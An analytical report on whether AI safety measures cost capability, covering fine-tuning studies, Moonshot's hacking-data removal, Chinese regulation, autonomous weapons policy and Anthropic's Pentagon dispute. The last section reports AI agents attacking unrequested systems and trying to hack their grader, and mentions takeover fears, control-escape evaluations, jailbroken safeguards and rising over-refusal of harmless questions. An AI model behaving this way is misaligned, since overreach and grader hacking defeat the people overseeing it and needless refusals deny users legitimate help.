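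Xie and colleagues also found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. This suggests that the model could already distinguish harmful requests from others and only had to learn to refuse them. Developers may therefore need far fewer safety training examples than the 1,000 used in these experiments, and less training should overwrite fewer skills.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, and mixed safety problems with mathematics, coding and general questions. Each training step moves the model's parameters in some direction. Their method calculates one direction that would improve safety, *s*, and another that would improve reasoning, *r*. If the two conflict, meaning that their inner product *s*·*r* is negative, the method replaces *s* with

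*s* − (*s*·*r* / |*r*|²) *r*.

The method removes the part of the safety step that would undo reasoning and keeps the rest. It is guaranteed to preserve reasoning exactly only when the steps are very small, but the researchers prove a limit on the loss that larger steps can cause.

The table gives average scores on tests of general ability. Each team used different tests, so the rows are comparable only within a study.

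| Study | Model size | Safety training | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | DirectRefusal | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| Huang and colleagues | 32 billion | SafeChain | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | DirectRefusal | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| Xie and colleagues | 7 billion | DirectRefusal, rewritten | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | Standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 65.5 | 61.8 |
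| Sun and colleagues | 7 billion | SAVeR² | 65.5 | 64.8 |
| Sun and colleagues | 14 billion | SAVeR² | 73.4 | 73.8 |

In the last two rows, the 7-billion-parameter model's average on the safety tests rose from 44% to 93%, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 66% to 94%. Even the standard method lowered capability by under four points, so much of the loss in the earlier studies probably came from fine-tuning on refusals alone.

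Sun and colleagues overstate their result when they say that their method effectively eliminates the safety tax. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell six points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, which its average obscures. Their comparison also favours the method, because the safety-trained model got extra practice on reasoning problems that the original model did not, and this may have masked a real loss. A fairer test would give the original model the same practice without the safety training.

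The method also made the 7-billion-parameter model refuse more harmless requests. On harmless questions chosen because they sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 4.7% to 22.3%. Without special training on harmless examples, the rate reached 47.7%. People asking ordinary questions would see far fewer refusals, but a nurse asking about overdoses might see many.

### What small models can show about large developers

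These experiments show that safety training can make a model much less capable, and that the size of the loss depends heavily on the method. They are weak evidence about how much capability Anthropic's or OpenAI's models lose, because a university team typically adds one short stage of training to someone else's finished model. A large developer can work on safety throughout training, check hundreds of abilities along the way and train again if one drops.

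A larger model might also have more room to learn refusals without losing other abilities, which would fit what Askell's team found in 2021. Sun and colleagues applied their method to DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. The loss is small, but MMLU is weak evidence of whether a model can still work on a program for several hours.

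The best evidence would be a frontier model's capability scores just before and just after safety training. Outsiders cannot get these scores because companies normally release only the finished model. They can compare finished models, as researchers at Huawei did in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026). Of the 32 open models they attacked with harmful prompts, the three that resisted best were all reasoning models, two of them from OpenAI. A model can therefore reason well and also resist harmful prompts, but the comparison does not measure how much better those three would have reasoned without safety training.

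### Moonshot removes hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published something close to the missing before-and-after comparison, though only for one ability. It was about to release Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot withdraw such a model or block its misuse after release, so Moonshot decided to make K3.1 Pro worse at hacking first.

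Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model getting steadily better at attacking software during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both, and the model kept its general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

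Moonshot then tested two versions on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the program and a short hint, and had to find a way to run code of its choice on the target. The version trained on the full data succeeded on 90.5% of tasks within three attempts, and the released version on 81.0%. Their predecessor, Kimi K3, had succeeded on 33% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

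Removing the data doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but undid only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. Moonshot defends the release by saying that rivals' closed models, already public for at least three months, are still better at hacking, so the release does not give anyone a new level of skill. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this, because the test is Moonshot's own.

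The measured loss was in hacking, the ability Moonshot wanted to limit, so it is not a safety tax in the usual sense. The question for the company's competitors is whether anything else suffered, which the two versions' hacking scores don't measure. The best available evidence is the released model's performance on other work, which is very strong. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical programming, against 66.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It also beat Kimi K3 on the company's internal test of long coding tasks, by 61.2% to 56.0%.

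Moonshot chose these tests and ran many of them itself. The new model had also received much more reinforcement learning than Kimi K3, which could have hidden a loss in ability. Still, any loss in ordinary programming ability was small enough to leave the model about level with one of the best American models. On 3 December, it also led all open-weight models on an independent index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

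Kimi K3 had already shown that a model's hacking ability can lag behind its general ability. When British and American government testers had it attack a simulated company network, it completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* offers a possible reason. An American official had accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's model, which means training its own model on the other's outputs. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its model's answers would have contained little on that subject for Moonshot to copy. If this is right, a safety limit kept a rival from acquiring the ability through distillation.

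The separation has limits, however. The released K3.1 Pro still solves four in five hacking tasks even though Moonshot removed its security data, presumably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. To get back down to 33%, Moonshot might also have had to remove a good deal of ordinary programming material, which would have reduced the model's general ability much more.

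### Safety grades and capability

Another test is whether the companies that take safety most seriously have fallen behind. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, assesses nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded each company in six areas on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

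| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Current harms | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | D- |

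The three companies with the best safety grades also make the strongest public models. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and its Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest of the three models in Moonshot's programming comparison. This is good evidence that developers don't have to choose between safety and capability, at least at the low level of safety that companies now practise.

Safety work did not necessarily make these companies capable. A company that can afford to train a leading model can also afford to hire safety researchers and pay outside testers, while a smaller company may have neither a frontier model nor a safety team because it lacks the money. Capability also creates a need for safety work, since a model too weak to help an attacker doesn't need elaborate protections.

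The grades also depend partly on openness. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The five companies that answered it have the five highest overall scores. Disclosure is valuable, but the amount a company publishes about a model doesn't show how dangerous the model is. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs.

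The order changes in the current harms category, which includes several tests of the models themselves. Anthropic is still first, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, both Chinese, get a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind and well above Meta. The overall table therefore exaggerates how much better the American companies' models behave.

DeepSeek's R1 shows that a model can be capable without strong safeguards. R1 matched OpenAI's o1 on standard tests, which put DeepSeek close behind the leader, but Huang and colleagues cite researchers who got past R1's safeguards with every one of their automatically generated attacks.

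### Does safety work pay for itself?

Some people argue that safety work makes models more capable. They say that a model is useful only if it does what its user wants, and that methods that make models controllable also make them easier to sell.

People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The training lowered GPT-3's scores on reading tests somewhat, but it made the model far more useful to its users. Most of that benefit, however, came from teaching the model to follow instructions, which a developer with no interest in safety would also want, so the result doesn't show that customers will pay for refusals.

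Customers seem to want some refusals. On 1 December 2026 Artificial Analysis launched a safety index to help businesses choose between models, along with a list of risks it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) explains that the score combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers similar harmless ones, so a model that refused everything would do badly. The index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, so a business loses nothing when its model refuses to help with them. There is no evidence yet that a better score leads to more sales.

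A company can also lose money directly because of doubts about its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June when a White House ban stopped it from selling two of its models.

Other limits lose business. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model. It also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development unilaterally if their models became too dangerous, and some cited competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes this as the erosion of a voluntary system before governments had a lasting replacement. The retreat suggests that not every safety measure pays for itself.

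Whether competition encourages a safety measure seems to depend on who benefits from it. A bank will pay for an assistant that follows its instructions and does not leak its customers' data. It gains much less from a model that refuses to help a stranger attack a power station, because most of that benefit goes to people who aren't paying for the model. Competition should therefore push developers towards the first kind of safety even without rules, and may push them away from the second.

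## How constrained rival states and armed forces are

The fourth premise is that rivals can skip safety measures that no customer will pay for. Such a measure puts a developer at a disadvantage only if they can. People who make this argument about AI usually have China in mind, but a Chinese company must pass a government review before it offers a chatbot to the public, and no American statute requires such a review. The premise is stronger for catastrophic risks and for weapons.

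### China's rules for civilian AI

China has regulated AI in stages, as Carr explains in *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* (2026). Some of the rules protect the public, and others protect the Communist Party's control over what people read.

| Rules | In force | Duties that mainly protect people | Duties that mainly protect the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Guard personal data, let users turn off personal recommendations, protect delivery workers, children and older people | Promote officially approved values, register algorithms that can sway opinion |
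| Synthetic media | January 2023 | Label material that people could mistake for real, protect data | Check users' identities, keep records |
| Generative AI services | August 2023 | Respect privacy and copyright, avoid discrimination, fix faults | Uphold "core socialist values", pass a security assessment and file details with the regulator |

Some duties, such as identity checks, help the police find dissidents as well as fraudsters who fake other people's voices.

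The generative AI rules cover only services offered to the public in China. A company can train a model of any size, test it and use it internally without seeking permission. The rules therefore limit release but do little to slow frontier research.

The first draft, from April 2023, was harsher. Nonzero's *Fear not the Chinese bots* cites the columnist Ezra Klein, who thought the draft much more restrictive than anything the United States or Europe was considering, and therefore doubted that China was racing at all. But the draft made developers responsible for the accuracy of their training data, while the final version required them only to take effective steps to improve it. The government also added the exemption for research. Nonzero had expected something like this, suggesting that a nervous government would restrict public uses of AI while pushing ahead in its own laboratories.

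### What censorship costs developers

Before releasing a chatbot to the public in China, a developer must test it against a technical standard published in February 2024. The developer must write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, including subversion, discrimination and copyright infringement. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a second set that it should answer. The 5% limit prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. Officials then run their own tests.

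The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that a company in Hangzhou had failed on its first attempt without clearly learning why, and that the whole process took months. Baidu, a Chinese search company, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but didn't open it to everyone until the end of August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Ordinary engineering may account for part of those five and a half months.

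That delay would be serious for a company with a lead of a few months. But developers have since learned what the officials want. The regulator had registered 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, so the review is no longer keeping many products off the market.

Censorship may also make a model worse at unrelated work. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike asked DeepSeek's R1 to write programs and varied the background in the request. Without any political reference, 19% of the programs had serious security flaws. When CrowdStrike said the program was for an industrial system in Tibet, 27% did. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of training the model to follow the party line, but it couldn't inspect the training to confirm this. If it was right, political censorship causes the same kind of performance loss as the safety tax, without making the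 model safer.

Nobody seems to have measured the whole burden. It is probably real but modest, and it falls mainly on products for Chinese users.

The burden may soon grow, because China is planning a comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026 officials of the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's planning agency, said they would speed up work on it. China still has no single national law on AI (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026). According to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports, the law would cover data, computing power, algorithms and the most important applications, and the government plans to protect workers whom AI displaces. The reports give no timetable, so the plan does not constrain anyone yet.

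### Catastrophic risk

Chinese developers have done less than the leading American ones to address the dangers that worry people like Amodei, such as models helping to make biological weapons or escaping human control. In the Future of Life Institute's index, the three Chinese companies got a D- or an F overall, while the top three American ones got a C or a C+. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026, only 3.6% of which came with a published safety report.

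However, nationality explains the grades poorly, since xAI, an American company, and Mistral, a French one, also got an F. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, would not speculate about whether the top three did well because they were American or because they were the richest and had been in the field longest.

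Chinese AI companies' safety practices have also changed quickly. Thorbecke reports that Tencent published an 81-page safety document for its Hy4 model, including tests by outsiders, the first such document from a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Moonshot reduced the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. These steps came within a few weeks, after several years with very few like them, and the companies chose what to disclose.

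The government's main document on these dangers is the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, from September 2026. Carr says it covers loss of control, misuse of chemical, biological and nuclear technology, repeated safety evaluations and ways for people to intervene in an emergency. It is guidance and lacks the legal force of the 2023 rules. Carr quotes the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describing the framework as an attempt to advance safety without heavy-handed regulation, but Carnegie wrote that about an earlier version in October 2025.

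Chinese officials often cite such documents as proof of responsibility. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes an analyst who says China is advancing technology and governance in parallel. That is a government's account of itself, and the legal requirements on companies are better evidence. Chinese companies must obey rules on political content, but precautions against catastrophic risk are mostly voluntary. American companies are in a similar position on catastrophic risk. A 2025 California law makes the largest developers publish their safety plans, but the companies' promises to pause were voluntary, and they have weakened them.

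The premise that rivals are less scrupulous is partly right about civilian AI. Chinese developers face limits that American developers do not, but few of those limits would stop a company from building a dangerous model. An American developer that delayed a training run for safety could not count on Chinese law to delay a rival's.

### What the Pentagon's directive forbids

Armed forces have more reason than companies to fear less scrupulous rivals, because a country cannot make up for losing a war the way a company can make up for a bad year. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, made this argument in an AI strategy that its secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed on 9 January. Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wanted commanders to have the newest models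 within 30 days of public release.

American policy does not require a person to approve each shot before a machine can kill, though many people believe it does. Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where and when to release such a weapon, and against what kind of target, may already have exercised enough judgment to meet this requirement.

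The directive requires the department to test an autonomous weapon under realistic conditions and show that it will behave as expected against an enemy trying to confuse it. Senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some need neither approval, including supervised systems that defend a ship or a base against sudden or massed attack. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews when the military need is urgent.

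These are limits on pace and careless use, and any secretary can change them. Hegseth's strategy also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The directive is a department policy, so the board could in principle waive its requirements.

### What China and Russia have said and done

China told a UN meeting in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but not on developing them. It defined such weapons so narrowly that the ban would cover almost nothing. A weapon would count only if, among other things, nobody could stop it after launch and it killed indiscriminately. A year later Mark Esper, then the US defence secretary, said that Chinese manufacturers were already selling drones advertised as able to carry out lethal strikes on their own.

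Russia has been more open in its opposition, arguing for years that existing law is sufficient and a new treaty unnecessary. In December 2023 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for urgent attention to autonomous weapons, which passed. China abstained, and the United States, under President Biden, voted in favour. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said a Russian attack drone, the V2U, could find and choose targets by itself, using a small computer made by the American company Nvidia. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing foreign parts in Russian weapons, but it also had the wreckage to examine.

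The most recent statements come from the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026. Thorbecke reports that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the leaders had agreed that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Thorbecke calls this the lowest imaginable bar. Neither side explained what counts as major or how the other could check compliance.

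On this evidence, Russia accepts no special limit on autonomous weapons and China accepts only a nominal one, which supports the premise that rivals are less scrupulous. But the United States has not given up autonomous weapons either, so it loses only the time that testing and review take.

### Google leaves Project Maven

American companies have sometimes set stricter limits than the government. In 2017 the Pentagon began Project Maven, which used software to pick out vehicles, buildings and people in drone video, a task that had overwhelmed its analysts. Google supplied some of the technology. In spring 2018 more than 3,000 of its employees signed a letter telling Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, that Google should not be in the business of war, and some employees resigned.

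On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until March 2019. Six days later Pichai published principles under which Google would not build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that broke international norms, but would keep working with the armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The Pentagon therefore had about nine months to find other suppliers, and several were available. Palantir, a data-analysis company, had taken over a large part of the work by the end of 2019, and Amazon and Microsoft also won Maven contracts. The project grew into the Maven Smart System, which handles far more than drone video. The Pentagon may have lost some months of good engineering when Google left, since Google was then perhaps the strongest AI company in the world, but the programme still expanded.

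Google also dropped its pledge on weapons, in February 2025. Its Gemini models were already on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI service, when Grok and ChatGPT joined in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Krishan notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also banned military uses and later reversed those bans.

### Anthropic's two limits

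Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a much narrower refusal. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the undisputed facts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

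In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. At a meeting on 24 February 2026 Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use a wartime production law to force it to provide the model without limits.

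The company refused. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei argued that today's models were too unreliable to run autonomous weapons. He did not object to such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He objected to mass surveillance on the grounds of rights, because the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing, and AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life.

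On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the department six months to change over. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, told Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here".

According to DW, department spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in either of the forbidden uses: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The dispute was mostly about who decides which uses are allowed. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a think tank close to the administration, objects that a vendor who reserves control over lawful uses creates uncertainty in operations.

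That worry is reasonable in general. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders suggested the department could phone for permission if it needed an exception. No commander would want to do that during a missile attack. Michael also feared that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a war, but the judge found undisputed evidence that the company could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The two limits existed only as written terms, and Anthropic could not see whether the department was obeying them.

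Two courts have since reached different conclusions. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but that the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation under a different law (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), by two votes to one. The majority said the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). These judges thought Anthropic could still restrict what the department did later, because it shapes each new version of Claude through training. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, saying that Congress had meant to stop sabotage and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions.

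On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear it.

### How long it took to replace Claude

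OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the department's break with Anthropic, but moving the work took about seven months. In early March the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. In April generals were telephoning small defence start-ups (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on its classified systems (Tech Times, 2026, *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude*).

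Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Defense Department's classified AI work had moved off Anthropic by 10 September, and Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The department missed its end-of-August deadline because Claude was built into so many systems, according to a BBC report summarized by 정 (2026, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). It had stopped using Claude by 5 October (Prensa Libre, 2026, *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*).

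It is harder to establish whether the armed forces lost any capability. They kept Claude during the changeover, and Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post, reports that it was helping Maven to identify and rank targets in Iran after the ban. Michael said the people using Maven liked the newer ChatGPT much better and found xAI's Grok far faster, but he had led the campaign against Anthropic and was unlikely to say that they missed Claude. He also criticized his own department for relying on one model, which he said was a mistake regardless of the quarrel. That criticism is sound, because a department with four suppliers can lose one without much harm.

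The changeover used up staff time, and new models arrived late. OpenAI had expected ChatGPT to join GenAI.mil in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived on 31 August, after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). The delay came from the department's own caution, not from Anthropic's limits. One official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because the government version could not run agents or connect to his email. If he was even roughly right, the department's security rules were hampering it more than the loss of any one supplier.

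The government also chose the disruption, since it could have kept Claude for everything Anthropic allowed and bought another model for the rest. Anthropic's limits ruled out two uses that the department said it did not want, while the ban stopped the department from using Claude at all.

Both cases show that one company's refusal achieves little when others will do the work. If every leading American developer had refused, which did not happen in either case, the Pentagon would have had nobody to do the work and might have had to go without a capability.

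### An enemy that lets machines fire first

An enemy whose weapons fire without human approval may shoot before a human opponent has decided what to do. Suppose a missile flying at 900 metres a second comes over the horizon 27 kilometres from a ship. The crew has 30 seconds to notice it, identify it, decide and hit it. If several arrive together, a person who must approve each shot will be too slow to save the ship. Jamming the radio link also makes a drone useless if it needs human approval to strike, but not if it can choose its own target. Both sides in Ukraine jam constantly, and both have fitted drones with software that steers them over the last stretch to a target without a pilot.

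This argument holds for missile defence, but American policy already reflects it. Navies have used guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles since around 1980, and the directive exempts such supervised defences from senior review. The argument is stronger for attack drones, because the reviews do apply to them, Russia has no equivalent, and soldiers could die if a weapon reaches the front a year late.

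But lives are also lost when a weapon fires at the wrong target. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries, which could run largely automatically, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original directive, describes how the Patriot's computer misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had seconds to decide and accepted the identification. Having a human in charge is therefore little protection if that person has no time to question the computer's output.

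A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the 2003 Iraq campaign counted about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft and nine Iraqi ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries engaged. With that many friendly flights, a system that wrongly shot down only one in 10,000 would destroy about four friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control. Commanders also tend to switch off a weapon they cannot trust, or keep their own aircraft away from it, and so lose the benefit of its speed.

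An enemy who accepts such losses might still gain an advantage if it has soldiers and drones to spare. Russia has shown a high tolerance for casualties. How much autonomy helps Russia depends on how often its autonomous weapons hit the right target, and neither side in Ukraine has any reason to publish that figure.

None of this gives much support to the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. The weapons that must react in seconds run small, specialized programs on board. A model like Claude runs in a data centre, so a drone that has lost its radio link could not use it. A large model would be more useful for directing many weapons at once. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to use AI agents from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", meaning the steps from finding a target to striking it. Using a large model this way could save a lot of time, but a single mistake could kill many people.

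Armed forces can gain much of that time without removing the human. Maven speeds up the search for targets and leaves the decision to an officer, which Anthropic's terms allowed. According to Krishan, the Washington Post reported a link between Claude and a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 girls. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that even such a use would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, because a person made the final decision. Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make autonomous weapons more reliable, but Amodei said the department did not accept.

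## How long safety limits delay the AI leader, and whether rivals would overtake

Chinese law would not require a Chinese developer to wait because an American developer had waited. Whether a safety limit in the United States lets China overtake therefore depends on how far ahead American developers are, how long the limit delays them, and how much of that delay their Chinese rivals share. There are many published estimates of the lead, a few of the delay, and hardly any of how much of the delay rivals would share.

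### How far behind the Chinese models are

From 2023 through 2025, US developers built every model at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that the research group Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

Several groups measured the gap again in 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), part of the standards agency NIST, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) followed in July. Britain's AI Security Institute compared models' hacking skills, as Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465*. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two indexes.

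| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, overall | About 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, hacking | About 4 months |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Epoch Capabilities Index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
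| scaling01 | Kimi K3, Artificial Analysis index | About 1.5 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's own figures put V4 Pro level with American models that were about two months old. CAISI found it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. On GPQA, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44%, Opus 4.6 scored 60% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%. A developer can train a model for a public test, or the questions can leak into its training data, but neither is likely with a private test. CAISI is part of the US government, which wants to lead in AI, but it chose its tests before it saw the results.

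To turn test scores into months, CAISI treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question. It assumes that a model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

It finds the model abilities and test difficulties that best fit all the results, then looks up when the best American models reached the Chinese model's current ability. Because the calculation includes difficulty, a model gains little from doing well on tests that nearly every model passes. The Epoch index works similarly. The Artificial Analysis index uses fixed weights, with 58% on agent tasks and short programming problems. That probably explains why Kimi K3 looks so much closer on it.

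These figures all measure the gap backward, as the time since the American frontier was where China is now. For a leader deciding whether it has time to wait, the time until China reaches today's American frontier matters more, and that has to be forecast. Using trend lines, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot and Z.ai would each take just under nine months to match Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic launched in April 2026, with a plausible range of about six and a half to twelve and a half months. If American models keep improving faster than Chinese ones, the forward gap will remain longer than the backward one.

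Release dates can also understate the lead. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before its launch. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their strongest models because they were unsure what the government would allow, and thinks their more thorough safety testing may hide another month of their lead. If so, the published gaps already reflect the delay from the leaders' current safety work, and only additional limits would shorten them.

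Some reports give the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which put China's shortfall in performance at 9% in May and 6% in June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at about 3% in October. These percentages can't be converted directly into months, because a 3% shortfall could take a few weeks to close or most of a year, depending on how fast scores are rising and how near they are to the top of the scale.

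The newest evidence is mixed. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index in October. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it reached the level of a closed American model on another index within 93 days, but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could widen to as much as nine months. Four months is a reasonable low estimate of the lead and seven months a reasonable middle one, and nobody can currently estimate it much better.

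### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic adopted

In his September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. Progress had sped up since the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program that was grading them. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

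Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where competition law stood in the way. The United States would then seek an agreement with China, while keeping its controls on chip exports. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the risks from the weaker models of that time.

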